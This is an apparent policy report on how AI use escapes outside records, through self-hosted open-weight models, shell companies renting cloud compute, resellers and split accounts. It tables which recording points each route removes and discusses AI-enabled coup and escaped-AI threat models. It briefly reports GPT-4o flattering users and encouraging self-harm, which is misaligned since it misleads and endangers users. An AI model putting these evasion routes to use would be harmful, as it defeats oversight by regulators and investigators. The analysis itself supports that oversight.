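# Evading AI usage transparency through open weights, local compute and intermediaries

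## What is recorded about AI use, and by whom

Usage transparency is the ability of outsiders to learn who uses an AI system, for what, and with how much computing power. It is separate from transparency about the model itself, such as test results or a description of the training data, which a company can publish before anyone uses the model. Information about use exists only once somebody runs the model, and it is spread across account databases, invoices, server logs and the records of any shop or bank an AI agent dealt with. (An AI agent is a system that pursues a goal by taking actions, such as browsing, ordering or writing code, with little human supervision.) Companies keep these records mostly to bill customers, fix faults and catch abuse, and oversight by outsiders is at best a side benefit.

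People and organisations that want to stay out of such records have four main routes. They can run an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, on private hardware. They can also rent computers through a shell company, buy access to a commercial model from a reseller, or spread a single project over many accounts and companies. How well each route works depends on which records were being kept and who held them.

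### Why outsiders would want to know

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, makes the most ambitious case for usage transparency. It examines how a small group could use AI to seize power in a state, including an established democracy. They argue that anyone who wants to take power by force needs soldiers, officials and engineers, and some of those people will refuse orders or tell others about the plan. Building a secret private army is close to impossible today because it takes many people a long time, and somebody notices. If AI systems can do the design, the planning and eventually the manufacturing, there will be no employees to reveal the project, and outsiders will lose a warning they used to get without effort.

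Forethought wants AI companies to share who is using their systems, for what, and with how much compute (computing power), so that others can notice illegitimate behaviour and step in. The amount of compute matters because it limits how many copies of a model an organisation can put to work. A request to analyse election law is more significant if it involves a hundred thousand copies working around the clock than if it involves one. Forethought estimates that AI companies could run millions or billions of copies of human-level AI by 2030 if the systems become as efficient as the brain.

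Forethought's proposal focuses on high-stakes uses, chiefly military work and AI research itself. It would give full details to trusted outsiders and a redacted version to the public. The list of recipients is deliberately wide, covering many of the AI company's own staff, government officials, legislators from all major parties, and expert bodies such as AI safety institutes. Independent auditors would check that the information is accurate. Forethought worries most about senior insiders, who may control the logs themselves.

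How persuasive this argument is depends on how likely one finds the scenario. Forethought acknowledges that the danger requires AI far more capable than the systems of April 2025, and its argument rests on reasoning about incentives, as there has been no AI-enabled coup to learn from. But there are also more ordinary arguments for keeping the same records. Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop (2024), in *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI*, point out that governments know little about how different sectors use AI. They would therefore struggle to notice if many employers screened CVs with the same few systems and shared the same biases. And an enforcement agency investigating a fraud committed with an AI agent has to find the person behind it. This is one reason Chan, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Visibility into AI Agents*, want information about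 where, why, how and by whom agents are used. Their definition is nearly the same as Forethought's, but it leaves out compute.

### Following one request

Suppose a freight company tells an AI agent to find cheaper cargo insurance and buy it. The freight company is the principal, the person or organisation on whose instructions the system acts. It uses software from a small vendor, which pays a provider, a company that runs an AI model and sells access to it. The provider rents servers from a cloud company, which leases some of its accelerators, the specialised chips that run AI models, from an investor. The agent fills in forms on an insurer's website and pays through a bank.

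The word "principal" comes from the law and economics of delegation, which *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) applies to AI. A standard worry in that field is that a principal cannot see what its agent is doing. Usage transparency concerns whether anyone else can find out who the principal is. The freight company may know exactly what its agent did, but others may be unable to find out that the company was behind it. Every other party in the chain is a possible recording point, a place where a third party can keep a record.

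The vendor, as the intermediary between the user and the provider, probably knows the most about the customer. It has a contract naming the freight company, a payment record, login details for individual employees and a count of their requests. The prompts usually pass through its servers too, and the vendor decides whether to store them.

Whoever runs a model can by default see everything that goes in and comes out, which is why Chan and colleagues build most of their proposals around this access. The provider knows less about who the users are. OpenAI's rules for its programming interface (API) list the non-content data the company collects: account information, billing, usage statistics, and profiles of end users who access the service directly. The freight company's staff access the vendor's software instead, so unless the vendor passes on a label for each customer, the provider may hold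 a complete transcript about cargo insurance under the vendor's name. The transcript is also less available than this suggests because, as Stein and colleagues note, application developers and their users often expect the company hosting the model to leave their data alone, apart from anonymous processing for safety or commercial reasons.

The cloud company's customer is the provider. The cloud company can record machine hours, network traffic and electricity, and from these it can often tell that somebody is running inference (using a trained model to get outputs) and on what scale. It normally wouldn't know that the freight company's requests were about insurance, and the provider's bill combines them with those of thousands of other customers. If a principal instead rents the machines directly and runs its own model on them, the cloud company has the principal's name, payment and volume,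 and may be the only outsider that does.

The investor who owns the chips has a lease, serial numbers and an address. From these, the investor can estimate the maximum amount of AI work the site could be doing, but can learn almost nothing about whose work it is.

Finally, the insurer and the bank know that a policy exists and that money moved. They also have a legal name, since an insurer has to know whom it is insuring. They may not know that an AI was involved, and each sees only the activity that touches its own service. One advantage of their records is that the provider cannot delete them. OpenAI warns its customers that whatever a model sends to an outside tool server falls under that server's retention policy.

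### Identifiers, monitoring and logs

So the provider holds most of the content, the vendor and the bank hold the principal's name, and the cloud company holds the total volume. Nothing requires them to give these records a common label that would let an investigator link them. Chan and colleagues propose three measures, the first of which is meant to supply that label.

An agent identifier is a marker attached to an AI agent's actions that shows which agent it is and who is responsible for it. On a request to a website, it could be a simple header, like the ones browsers already send. It can point to a record called an agent card, which describes the underlying model, the agent's goals and permissions, and the people involved, including the user. For example, a regulator that receives complaints about a financial scam could match the identifier on the transactions to a card, then ask the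 company running the agent to investigate or shut it down. A simpler identifier would show only that some agent was involved, which would be enough for statistics but not much help in investigating the scam.

Real-time monitoring software checks an agent's activity as it happens and flags or blocks anything that looks wrong. It does not require anyone to store data, which makes it attractive to customers with secrets. However, it catches only what it can recognise immediately, such as a breach of a clear rule, an exceeded usage cap or an odd pattern. Kolt doubts that monitoring in general works well when agents make decisions nobody can interpret, at a speed and scale no human overseer can match.

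Activity logs, or usage logs, are stored records of a system's inputs and outputs. Investigators can use them to reconstruct events and link those events to a user's choices. Chan and colleagues argue that logs may have to be kept long after an agent stops running, because some harms appear late.

All three measures work best at the provider, and the paper admits what follows from that: a malicious actor could download an agent and run it privately to avoid detection. Nor do its authors call for immediate adoption, because they take the risks to privacy and of concentrated power seriously. What a regulator needs, then, is a way to judge whether any given record would hold up against somebody who is trying to avoid it. Three tests will do:

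1. A record still exists after the evasion.
2. The record can lead to the principal, and not merely to an account name or a newly registered company. For a company this may mean finding the beneficial owner, the natural person who ultimately owns or controls it.
3. Somebody independent of the principal can read the record in time to act.

Monitoring without storage can be timely but leave no record to investigate. A log kept in the principal's own safe provides a record of who used the AI, but that record may not be independent of the principal. An identifier helps establish who used the AI only if somebody has verified the name behind it.

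### What European law requires

The EU AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, includes a duty to keep logs for high-risk AI systems, but the duty does not apply yet. This legal category includes uses such as recruitment and remote biometric identification, as well as AI in certain regulated products. In the Act, "provider" means the developer who puts a system on the market, and "deployer" means the organisation that uses it.

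According to the European Commission's *Article 12* page, a high-risk system must be technically able to record events automatically over its lifetime. Article 19, as reproduced by the legal site activeMind.legal, requires developers to keep those logs for at least six months, and the Commission's *Article 26* page describes a similar duty for organisations that use the system. Each duty covers only logs that the party controls, so a developer may have none to keep if a customer runs the system on the customer's own machines.

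These rules were due to take effect on 2 August 2026. An amending law known as the Digital Omnibus, which according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) entered into force on 27 July, postponed them with six days to spare. The final text from the Council of the EU (2026) sets the new dates:

| Type of high-risk system | Log-keeping duties apply from |
|---|---|
| Listed uses (Annex III), such as recruitment | 2 December 2027 |
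| AI in regulated products (Annex I) | 2 August 2028 |
| Older systems intended for public authorities | Compliance by 2 August 2030 |
| Other systems already on the market at the relevant date | Only after a significant change in design |

The last row matters because a system that reaches the market before the deadline stays outside the requirements until somebody substantially modifies it, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) also explains. A recruitment tool launched in November 2027 and then left unchanged might never have to keep logs.

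Even once the duties apply, they will cover only part of what usage transparency requires. Article 12 requires logging of events that help to identify risks and monitor how the system operates. It prescribes minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, where the log must show the time of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who verified the result. It does not require a record of the compute consumed or the identity of a principal behind the organisation using the system. A company that uses a general-purpose model to write its software or run its research is also usually not operating a high-risk system.

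The Omnibus did give the AI Office, the European Commission's AI regulator, more power to inspect records. The Office becomes the sole supervisor of AI systems whose developer also made the underlying general-purpose model, which would include most well-known chatbots. Its officials may enter business premises in the Union, copy records and order a company to retain data. This exclusive power covers customers only when they belong to the same corporate group as the developer, so national authorities still supervise a separate business that uses the chatbot. That division is awkward when the business holds the prompts, because the developer and the records then fall under different supervisors.

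### Contracts without logs

Customers, rather than providers, increasingly keep the records of AI use. Chan and colleagues found that cloud companies were already selling "no logging" offers to some customers by early 2024, although Google's version still kept logs for 72 hours. These offers are legal, and they leave gaps in the record even when no one is trying to evade anything.

By default, OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs, which may include prompts and responses, for up to 30 days. It can keep them longer if the law requires it or if doing so is reasonably necessary to protect its services or third parties from harm. An investigator who first hears of an incident five weeks later may find that the content has been deleted. Approved customers can get Zero Data Retention, under which OpenAI does not keep prompts or responses after processing a request. OpenAI still keeps these customers'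 account, billing and usage data. It must also by law report apparent child sexual abuse material, and it keeps flagged images for review whatever the contract.

Some misuse only becomes visible across several requests, so a system that checks each request without keeping it can miss the pattern. At a briefing reported in Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), OpenAI's Aleah Houze gave the example of someone who asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation and about remote access in a later one. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes the company's solution, a system called Private Safety Processing. The content stays on the customer's infrastructure, or on OpenAI's under encryption keys that only the customer holds. Automated software looks for patterns across interactions and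 sends OpenAI the category and severity of any alert, but not the text that triggered it.

From 9 June 2026, Anthropic kept prompts and outputs from its most capable models for 30 days on every platform, even for business customers used to zero retention, according to its *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models*. The company called this "essential to detect and prevent sophisticated attacks that span multiple requests" and correctly predicted that customers would dislike it. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) reported that by early September Anthropic was backing away from the policy under pressure from enterprises. On 23 November, *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* (Bonifacic, 2026) reported that enterprise customers can now keep prompts and responses on their own servers. Thirty days is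 still the standard rule for these models unless Anthropic has expressly authorised something else, according to its *Turn on data retention for a Workspace*.

With both companies, the full record can still exist, but the customer holds it, and that customer may be the one under investigation. The provider can report that an account triggered a serious alert of a certain type, but an authority has to go to the customer to learn what happened. OpenAI reserves the right to withdraw zero retention from a particular customer to investigate or prevent severe risks. It promises the customer written notice in advance, which is fair to a legitimate business but also lets a dishonest one stop before OpenAI starts retaining its data.

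### Private use, concealment and the four routes

Most customers who want these terms have ordinary reasons. OpenAI mentions health data, financial records and proprietary research. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia, Palantir, and others restrict advanced AI model usage over privacy concerns* relays a report that large technology companies are limiting their use of advanced models to protect customers' intellectual property. *While OpenAI and Anthropic battle over data privacy* (Forlini, 2026) describes businesses turning to open models for guaranteed control of their data. That leads to self-hosting, or running a model on hardware the user owns or rents, with no provider in between.

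Self-hosting is therefore poor evidence of bad intent. A hospital that runs a model on its own hardware and shows the health regulator its logs on request is not evading transparency. A principal conceals its AI use when it deliberately keeps information from someone entitled to it, for instance by putting a false customer name on a contract. Private use and concealment can look identical from the outside, but private use is presumably far more common, so a regulator that treated every missing log as suspicious would spend nearly all its time investigating legitimate users such as hospitals and banks.

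The routes also do quite different damage to the record:

| Route | Recording points it removes or weakens | What usually remains |
|---|---|---|
| Running an open-weight model on private hardware | Removes the intermediary and the provider; on owned machines, the cloud company too | Hardware purchases, electricity use, effects on tools and institutions |
| Renting computers through a shell company | Removes the provider if the renter self-hosts; weakens the cloud company's record, which names the shell | Machine hours, payments, effects |
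| Buying access through a reseller | Weakens the provider's record, which names the reseller | Any content the provider keeps; any customer details the reseller keeps |
| Spreading a project over many accounts and providers | Weakens every record by cutting it into fragments | All the fragments, in separate hands |

Only private hardware removes most of the points in the chain where AI use is recorded. Resellers and split accounts leave those points in place but make it harder to link the records to the principal, or for anyone to see the whole project.

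A principal's ability to avoid being recorded also depends on money. A lone user with one good computer can avoid a provider's logs but cannot run much AI, and has no staff to manage a network of companies. A well-funded company can buy thousands of accelerators and hire lawyers to set up subsidiaries, but its operation is harder to hide physically because large deployments consume noticeable resources, as Chan and colleagues observe. A state may be able to order its domestic cloud companies, banks and utilities not to disclose their records, so the electricity records that would expose a company may be unavailable to anyone independent of the state.

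## Running open-weight models on private hardware

Developers release an open-weight model as a set of files. On 4 November 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI put the files of Kimi K3.1 Pro, the strongest open model of late 2026, on the sharing site Hugging Face. The page, Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, also includes instructions for running the model with standard software. Anyone with enough hardware can download the files and run the model, and none of their requests to it has to leave the building. If the freight company from the earlier example did this, neither the vendor nor the provider would be involved, so the provider would have no transcript of the agent's work.

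### What each party sees after the download

For the eleven days between the announcement of K3.1 Pro and the release of its weights, customers had to use a hosted service, which could keep records of their accounts, bills and requests. Since then, Moonshot has seen only the customers who still choose its own service. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) lists this loss of visibility first among misuse risks. After release, a developer can no longer watch deployments, spot patterns of abuse or trace an incident to its source. The Chinese company Z.ai co-wrote the framework and publishes open-weight models, so it has little reason to exaggerate the problem. A developer can ship monitoring software with the weights, but *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) notes that users can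 easily switch it off.

The host site can record a model's download but very little of what happens afterwards. *Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI* (Mai, Heine and colleagues, 2026) examines how a regulator could track the use of open models to make sexual abuse imagery. Host sites record download counts, which older model a new one is listed as derived from, and any sample images that users upload. Much of this information is self-reported and easy to falsify, and it is unavailable when people share models on file-sharing sites or in private forums.

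A cloud company's record is only as reliable as its customer checks, and no such record exists if the user owns the machines. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion in studying how to detect AI systems that have escaped human control. The 14 experts interviewed for the paper considered network traffic to the few large companies that run advanced models for others the most trustworthy lead. A model on the user's own machine produces no such traffic, and the paper finds that outsiders can observe less as deployments move from the cloud to fully local machines.

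Developers cannot recall a model's weights once they have released them publicly. Casper and colleagues illustrate this with two OpenAI models. After OpenAI updated GPT-4o in April 2025, outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and the company restored the old version. It could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, because it had released that model's weights. OpenAI could delete its own copy and ask host sites to delete theirs, but all remaining copies would still work. Similarly, a fix would reach only the users who chose to install it.

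A regulator therefore can't fix a missing record later by ordering the developer to start logging. The developer has to arrange any controls or data collection before it releases the weights. Z.ai at first gave only selected security partners access to GLM-5.3, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), though by October researchers counted it as an open-weight model. Moonshot removed cybersecurity data from K3.1 Pro's training before releasing the weights. *Kimi K3.1 Pro 출시* (2026), a Korean summary of the company's announcement, reports that this lowered the model's score on an internal hacking test from 90.5% to 81.0%. Such measures can reduce what a private user can do, but they don't record who the user is.

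### The hardware for one copy and for a hundred thousand

Memory sets the minimum cost of self-hosting, because a model runs fast only if all its parameters are in the accelerators' memory. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at 4 bits each, takes up 500 GB. One widely used type of data-centre accelerator has 141 GB. Four of them have 564 GB, which leaves only 64 GB for the intermediate results that the software has to store for every conversation in progress. A standard server with eight accelerators has 1,128 GB, which leaves 628 GB.

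K3.1 Pro is almost three times as large. 问舟 (2026), in *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*, gives its size as 2.8 trillion parameters, which take up about 5.6 TB at 16 bits each or 1.4 TB at 4 bits. Ten accelerators would just hold the 4-bit version, but in practice the owner would want two eight-accelerator servers, which would leave about 850 GB of memory free. The model uses only about 104 billion parameters for each token (a word or part of a word), which makes it quicker and cheaper to run. All the parameters still have to stay in memory, because different tokens use different ones.

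An eight-accelerator server of this class cost a few hundred thousand dollars in 2025. If two of them cost $800,000, the same money would buy 80 billion output tokens from Moonshot's own service at its October 2026 price of $10 per million. Self-hosting also adds the cost of electricity and staff. A light user who buys the servers anyway wants something besides tokens, perhaps confidentiality or a guarantee that the service won't change or disappear, but nobody can tell which from the purchase alone.

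Two servers fit in an ordinary machine room, but they can't do the work of a huge organisation. Copies of a model on the same machines can share one set of weights, so each extra copy needs only its own working memory. Suppose an agent on a long task needs 17 GB. The 850 GB left over would then support 50 agents, or 500 if each needed only 1.7 GB. (These are illustrative figures, and the chips may run out of processing speed before they run out of memory.) A principal who wanted a hundred thousand agents working around the clock would need this many machines:

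| | 500 agents per pair of servers | 50 agents per pair of servers |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerators | 3,200 | 32,000 |
| Servers at $400,000 each | $160 million | $1.6 billion |
| Power at 10 kW per server | 4 MW | 40 MW |

A principal can secretly run one copy of a capable model, or a few hundred, on a small company's budget. A hundred thousand copies require a data centre, with chip suppliers and a grid connection, and chip tracking becomes relevant at that size. Open weights remove the provider's record of use at any scale, but the physical evidence grows with the number of copies.

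### How far behind the closed models are they?

Private use matters more if the models available for it are good. The most recent measurement is in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, by the machine-learning researcher Raschka (2026). He measures an open model's lag by finding the first day on which a publicly available closed model scored at least as high on an index that combines many tests. On 3 December 2026, the open model K3.1 Pro scored 337 points, which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. Amazon's Ergo, the leading American open model, scored 323 and was 177 days behind. The best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

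The lag grows every day until someone releases a better open model. K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights were released, compared with 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B in 2024 and 130 days for DeepSeek-R1 in 2025, so open developers have mostly kept pace with the frontier without overtaking it.

The research group Epoch AI avoids the dependence on release dates by averaging over time. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open model and found the latest date on which the leading closed model was not significantly better. The average lag was four months. This test is generous because an open model counts as having caught up if it wins in just 5% of the statistical resamples. If its estimated score has to be strictly higher, the lag grows to six months. Epoch AI adds that the true gap may be larger, since open models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps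 because their developers tune them to the public ones, and companies with closed models don't always release their best ones.

The first of these reasons has some support. *how far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, used 17 benchmarks and found that open models lagged by four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. Results also vary widely by task. K3.1 Pro scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests work at a computer's command line, just behind the 66.4% of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. On ProgramBench, which requires rebuilding whole programs, it scored 31.5 against 65.0 for the closed competition, according to the Korean summary. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reports that the model beat OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on a broad index but came only 13th in a ranking based on more than 17,500 real agent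 sessions.

Other measurements use different tasks. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares the length of the jobs that models can complete. The British AI Security Institute (AISI) and its American counterpart, CAISI, both tested Z.ai's GLM-5.2 on cybersecurity. The newer GLM-5.3 leads the open models in Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a dated list of the group's findings, includes a test on assembling IKEA furniture, where open models lag by about seven months.

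| Measured by | Date | What was compared | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | 3 December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, general index | 93 days |
| Raschka | 3 December 2026 | Amazon Ergo, general index | 177 days |
| Barry | October 2026 | GLM-5.3, cybersecurity | 6–7 months |
| Mozilla | September 2026 | Length of tasks completed | About 4.4 months |
| AISI | Model of June 2026 | GLM-5.2, cybersecurity | 4–7 months |
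| CAISI | Model of June 2026 | GLM-5.2, general capability | About 6 months |
| Epoch AI | January–May 2026 | Best open model each day | 4 months |
| Epoch AI | August 2025 | Models on one gaming chip | 6–12 months |

The last row covers hardware that an individual might own. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that a single RTX 5090, a top gaming chip priced at under $2,500, could run models that matched the best closed models of six to twelve months earlier. Epoch called this consistent with its estimate at the time that open models of any size lagged by 5 to 22 months. That October it estimated that the best open models had lagged by an average of only about three months since January 2023. Subtracting that lag from the August estimate would put a home user very roughly three to nine months behind the best open model. The practical gap may be wider because small models are more likely to be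 tuned for particular tests, and the August estimate is now more than a year old. The RTX 5090 has 32 GB of memory, so K3.1 Pro's weights alone would fill 44 of these chips.

For a regulator, the lag is roughly how long a provider's logs can cover a new capability before people can get something similar without a provider. A few months is short, given that the EU's log-keeping duties alone slipped by more than a year. But a principal who insists on the newest capability still has to use somebody else's servers, and may decide that privacy isn't worth being four months behind.

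### How many people run them privately

Download counts are the most accessible evidence, but they are hard to interpret. Casper and colleagues report over 3 million downloads a month of gpt-oss-120b from Hugging Face. That figure can't be a count of users, because an automated system may download the same files every time it restarts, and a bank may download them once for ten thousand employees. It also doesn't measure how much work people do with the model. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, say that nobody used DeepSeek-R1 for economically valuable work, despite the excitement about it in January 2025. They think open models began to be used for such work in the summer of 2026, with GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.

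People can use an open-weight model without hosting it themselves. Epoch AI's data list several open models under the names of Fireworks and Together, companies that run such models for customers and can keep the same logs as OpenAI. If most use of open models goes through such companies, much less of it is private than the download figures suggest.

*Open AI in the Wild* (Lee, Howison and colleagues, 2026) is the best account of people who run models themselves. It draws on 52,518 posts and 731,615 comments made between March 2023 and January 2025 on r/LocalLLaMA, a Reddit forum about running models locally. Software sorted the posts by topic, and a researcher read and coded the most discussed threads from the relevant topics. Members wanted privacy, room to experiment, and a model that a company couldn't change or withdraw. Some also wanted to escape what they saw as censorship by the AI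 companies. The difficulty of the software and the better performance of closed models put people off.

These motives are mostly mundane, but the study doesn't estimate how many people run models privately. Its subjects are enthusiasts who discuss their setups in public, which someone hiding a project would be unlikely to do. The data also end before open models became good enough for much of today's agent work.

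Internet scans can find some self-hosted servers directly, because badly configured machines respond to requests from anyone. A scan gives a minimum count of exposed machines. It can't reach servers behind a firewall, where a hospital or bank would normally keep them, so a fall in the count might mean only that owners had improved their security. A regulator can't determine total private use from any of these sources, let alone how much of it involves concealment.

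### What can still be traced

A download can leave some evidence. Many developers require users to provide contact details and agree to an acceptable-use policy before they can get the files. Mai and colleagues point out that this can record who obtained a model but can't control what happens to it afterwards. The record is only as accurate as the details people enter, and it covers only the first recipient. It would be most useful for confirming a suspicion, such as by showing that a company under investigation downloaded a particular model a week before an incident.

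Licences, including K3.1 Pro's own, give the developer legal rights against users who break the terms. But to enforce a licence, the developer has to find out who the user is and what they did, information it lacks when the model runs on private hardware. Companies that expect to be audited or sued would probably comply with a clause requiring large users to identify themselves, but few others would.

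A watermark is a hidden signal that shows where something came from. Some watermarks are patterns in a model's outputs, such as a faint pattern in an image or in the choice of words. If separate software adds the pattern while the model is running, whoever runs the model can leave that software out. Developers can instead train the signal into the weights, but Mai and colleagues find mixed evidence on whether it survives further training. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in *International AI Safety Report*, warn that people can remove, forge or degrade such signals with fairly simple processing. Forgery could be the worst of these for an investigator, because a forged watermark can point to the wrong model.

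Even an intact watermark usually identifies the model, not the principal. Everyone who downloads K3.1 Pro gets the same weights, so a mark in its output would only narrow the search to everyone with a copy. Casper and colleagues note that a watermark can also identify a single copy of a model. During a limited release, a developer could give each partner a differently marked version and record who received which. This no longer works once everyone can download the same file.

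Watermarks are more helpful when the police already have a suspect. Mai and colleagues give the example of an abusive image on a seized device. If the image's watermark matches a model on the same device, the match can help show that the owner made the image rather than downloaded it.

Model fingerprints identify which model somebody is running, even if the user has renamed it. Researchers can compare two sets of weights to test whether they were trained independently, or work out which models descend from which. This could reveal that a company's supposedly original model is a modified copy of Kimi, and help Kimi's developer enforce its licence. Comparing weights requires access to them, which an investigator can get from a public hosting site or with a search warrant, but not from a private server that nobody knows about.

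### If rivals can download the same model

One argument for worrying less about private use is that anyone can download open weights. If a group secretly runs K3.1 Pro, its competitors, the police and the opposition party can all download the same model. Forethought's scenario, in which a small group uses AI to seize power, is most frightening when the group has capabilities that nobody else can get, and open weights make that kind of monopoly harder to keep.

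This argument is good when applied to the model itself, but much weaker when applied to differences in how many copies each side can run. Using the earlier figures, a group with 32,000 accelerators could run 100,000 agents, while a rival with two servers could run 50, so the group would have 2,000 times the workforce with the same model. Tse and colleagues make a related point that the largest open models need so much compute and expertise that the added misuse risk from them is concentrated among well-resourced actors.

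Private improvements weaken the argument further. Moonshot built K3.1 Pro from the same base as Kimi K3, mainly by adding much more training that rewards successful work, with some design changes. In the ranking of real agent sessions, K3.1 Pro had an estimated advantage of 5.1% over an average model, compared with 0.9% for Kimi K3. Moonshot announced the new version, but another organisation with the skill and compute could improve a public model without telling anyone, and its rivals would believe they had the same tool. It is unclear how large an advantage this could produce outside a leading AI company, since few organisations could match Moonshot's effort.

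Attackers may still have an advantage when defenders have the same model. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a security breach. Its chief, Clem Delangue, argues that such systems can fend off millions of other attacks. In the same article, a critic named Papadatos calls this overstated, because a hospital can't change its tactics in a week as a ransomware gang can. Epoch AI's work on GLM-5.3 supports Papadatos, at least in software security. Its researchers used the model to turn Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users had received the fixes, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each. Having their own copy of GLM-5.3 wouldn't protect users who were still waiting for the update.

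Equal access also does not help someone who has already been harmed. A fraud victim needs to know who committed the fraud, and being able to run the same model does not help them find out. Rivals' access to the weights is a reason to worry less about a secret monopoly on capability, but it still matters who is using the model, and it matters more as the amount of compute grows.

### The case for open weights

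Open weights are useful partly because of the same features that make their use hard to observe. A clinic can analyse patient records without sending them to another company, and a team in a place with poor internet access can keep working. Tse and colleagues list both kinds of use as benefits, along with adapting models to languages and professions that commercial developers neglect. Mozilla describes a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand that builds speech models under a licence that keeps the recordings with the communities that supplied them, and farmers in East Africa who diagnose diseased cassava leaves with a model that runs on a phone with no signal.

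Autonomy matters to businesses as well as hobbyists. A company that rents access to a closed model can lose it if the provider raises prices, withdraws the model or gets into a dispute with a government, but a company with its own copy can keep using it for as long as the hardware lasts. Developers cannot recall a downloaded model, which guarantees continued access for users who depend on it but creates a serious problem for regulators.

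Open weights also spread power. They let smaller firms and poorer countries build on advanced systems, and they let researchers examine a model without the developer's permission. Casper and colleagues mention that the release of DeepSeek-R1 made independent safety research possible on a model close to the frontier. These benefits complicate the case for restricting open release for the sake of usage transparency. If all advanced AI ran on the servers of three or four companies, outsiders could in principle get excellent records of its use. But those companies would also have enormous power, and Forethought's main concern was that senior insiders might abuse it.

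The advocates have interests of their own. Z.ai publishes open models, and Mozilla has campaigned for open technology since its founding. But the r/LocalLLaMA members described the same advantages from experience. A practical objection to restriction is that it can't reach models already in circulation. K3.1 Pro will remain available to anyone who has kept a copy, though it will fall further behind as closed models improve.

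Open models are more transparent, as their supporters often say, in that anyone can inspect the weights, test for bias and check some of the developer's claims. This openness is incomplete, since Mozilla examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none supplied the information about training data that the standard definition of open source requires. Even if a developer published all of that information, including every training document, outsiders would still not know who was running the model. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar distinction, listing downstream impacts separately from training data, safety practices and pre-release testing among the subjects on which the public lacks information.

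Open weights can still help an auditor who has some evidence that a model was used. If a hospital hands over its logs, the auditor can download the same model, repeat the requests and check whether the recorded answers are plausible. With a closed model, the auditor would need the provider's cooperation, and the provider might have retired that version. A legal duty to keep such logs and produce them on demand would reach hospitals, banks and other organisations that already answer to regulators. It would do little about principals who self-host without the regulator's knowledge, and strict rules for providers alone might encourage more principals to move to private models.

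## Renting cloud computing through shell companies

A principal that can't afford a data centre can rent one. The earlier estimate was that a hundred thousand agents would need up to 32,000 accelerators, in servers costing $1.6 billion. At an illustrative $3 per accelerator-hour, renting that many accelerators would cost about $69 million a month. Renting involves an outsider again, because the cloud company records who the customer is and measures the customer's usage. If the principal rents through a shell company (one with little or no business of its own), the cloud company still measures the usage but records the shell company as the customer.

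### What the cloud company can see

To bill a customer, a cloud company needs a name, a means of payment, and a record of which chips the customer used and when. Egan and Heim (2023) observe in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* that cloud companies already bill by the chip-hour, which anyone can convert into a total number of computing operations. An Nvidia H100, the standard accelerator when they wrote, performs at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second at the precision commonly used for training. At 40% of that speed, an hour of H100 time is roughly 1.4 × 10¹⁸ operations. The cloud company can calculate this without reading anything the customer has stored.

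Timing gives a few more clues. Thousands of chips running at full capacity for three months are probably training a model, while a load that rises every weekday morning is more likely to be inference for office workers. Timing would not show what those workers use the model for, which could be drafting contracts or writing propaganda.

The cloud company may know just as little about who the customer is. When Egan and Heim wrote, no US rule required cloud companies to verify a customer's identity before providing access to advanced AI chips. Even a company that did check would normally learn only who had signed the contract, not who owned the signatory.

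How much else it knows depends on what it is selling. The US standards institute NIST divides cloud services into three types, and much of the argument in Congress has been about which of them the law should cover:

| Type of service | What the customer gets | What the cloud company can usually see |
|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure as a service (IaaS) | Bare machines, on which it installs its own software | Payment, chip-hours, network traffic |
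| Platform as a service (PaaS) | A managed environment for training or running models | The above, plus the tools used and the size and settings of each job |
| Software as a service (SaaS) | A finished product, such as a chatbot | The above, plus prompts and outputs if the contract allows |

Customers who run an open-weight model on rented bare infrastructure host the model themselves, but the cloud company that owns the machines still has more control than a chip seller. *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)* (Heim and Egan, 2023) compares the two for the Commerce Department. A seller can check the first buyer, but after that it can't see who has the chips or stop them from being used. A cloud company can measure each customer's use and cut it off at any time. A regulator can therefore deal more easily with a principal that rents machines in a data centre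 than with one that owns them, provided somebody knows who the principal is.

### Know-your-customer checks

Banks have to verify their customers' identities before serving them, and often have to monitor their accounts afterwards. Egan and Heim want cloud companies to run the same kind of know-your-customer (KYC) checks on anyone who uses a very large amount of AI computing.

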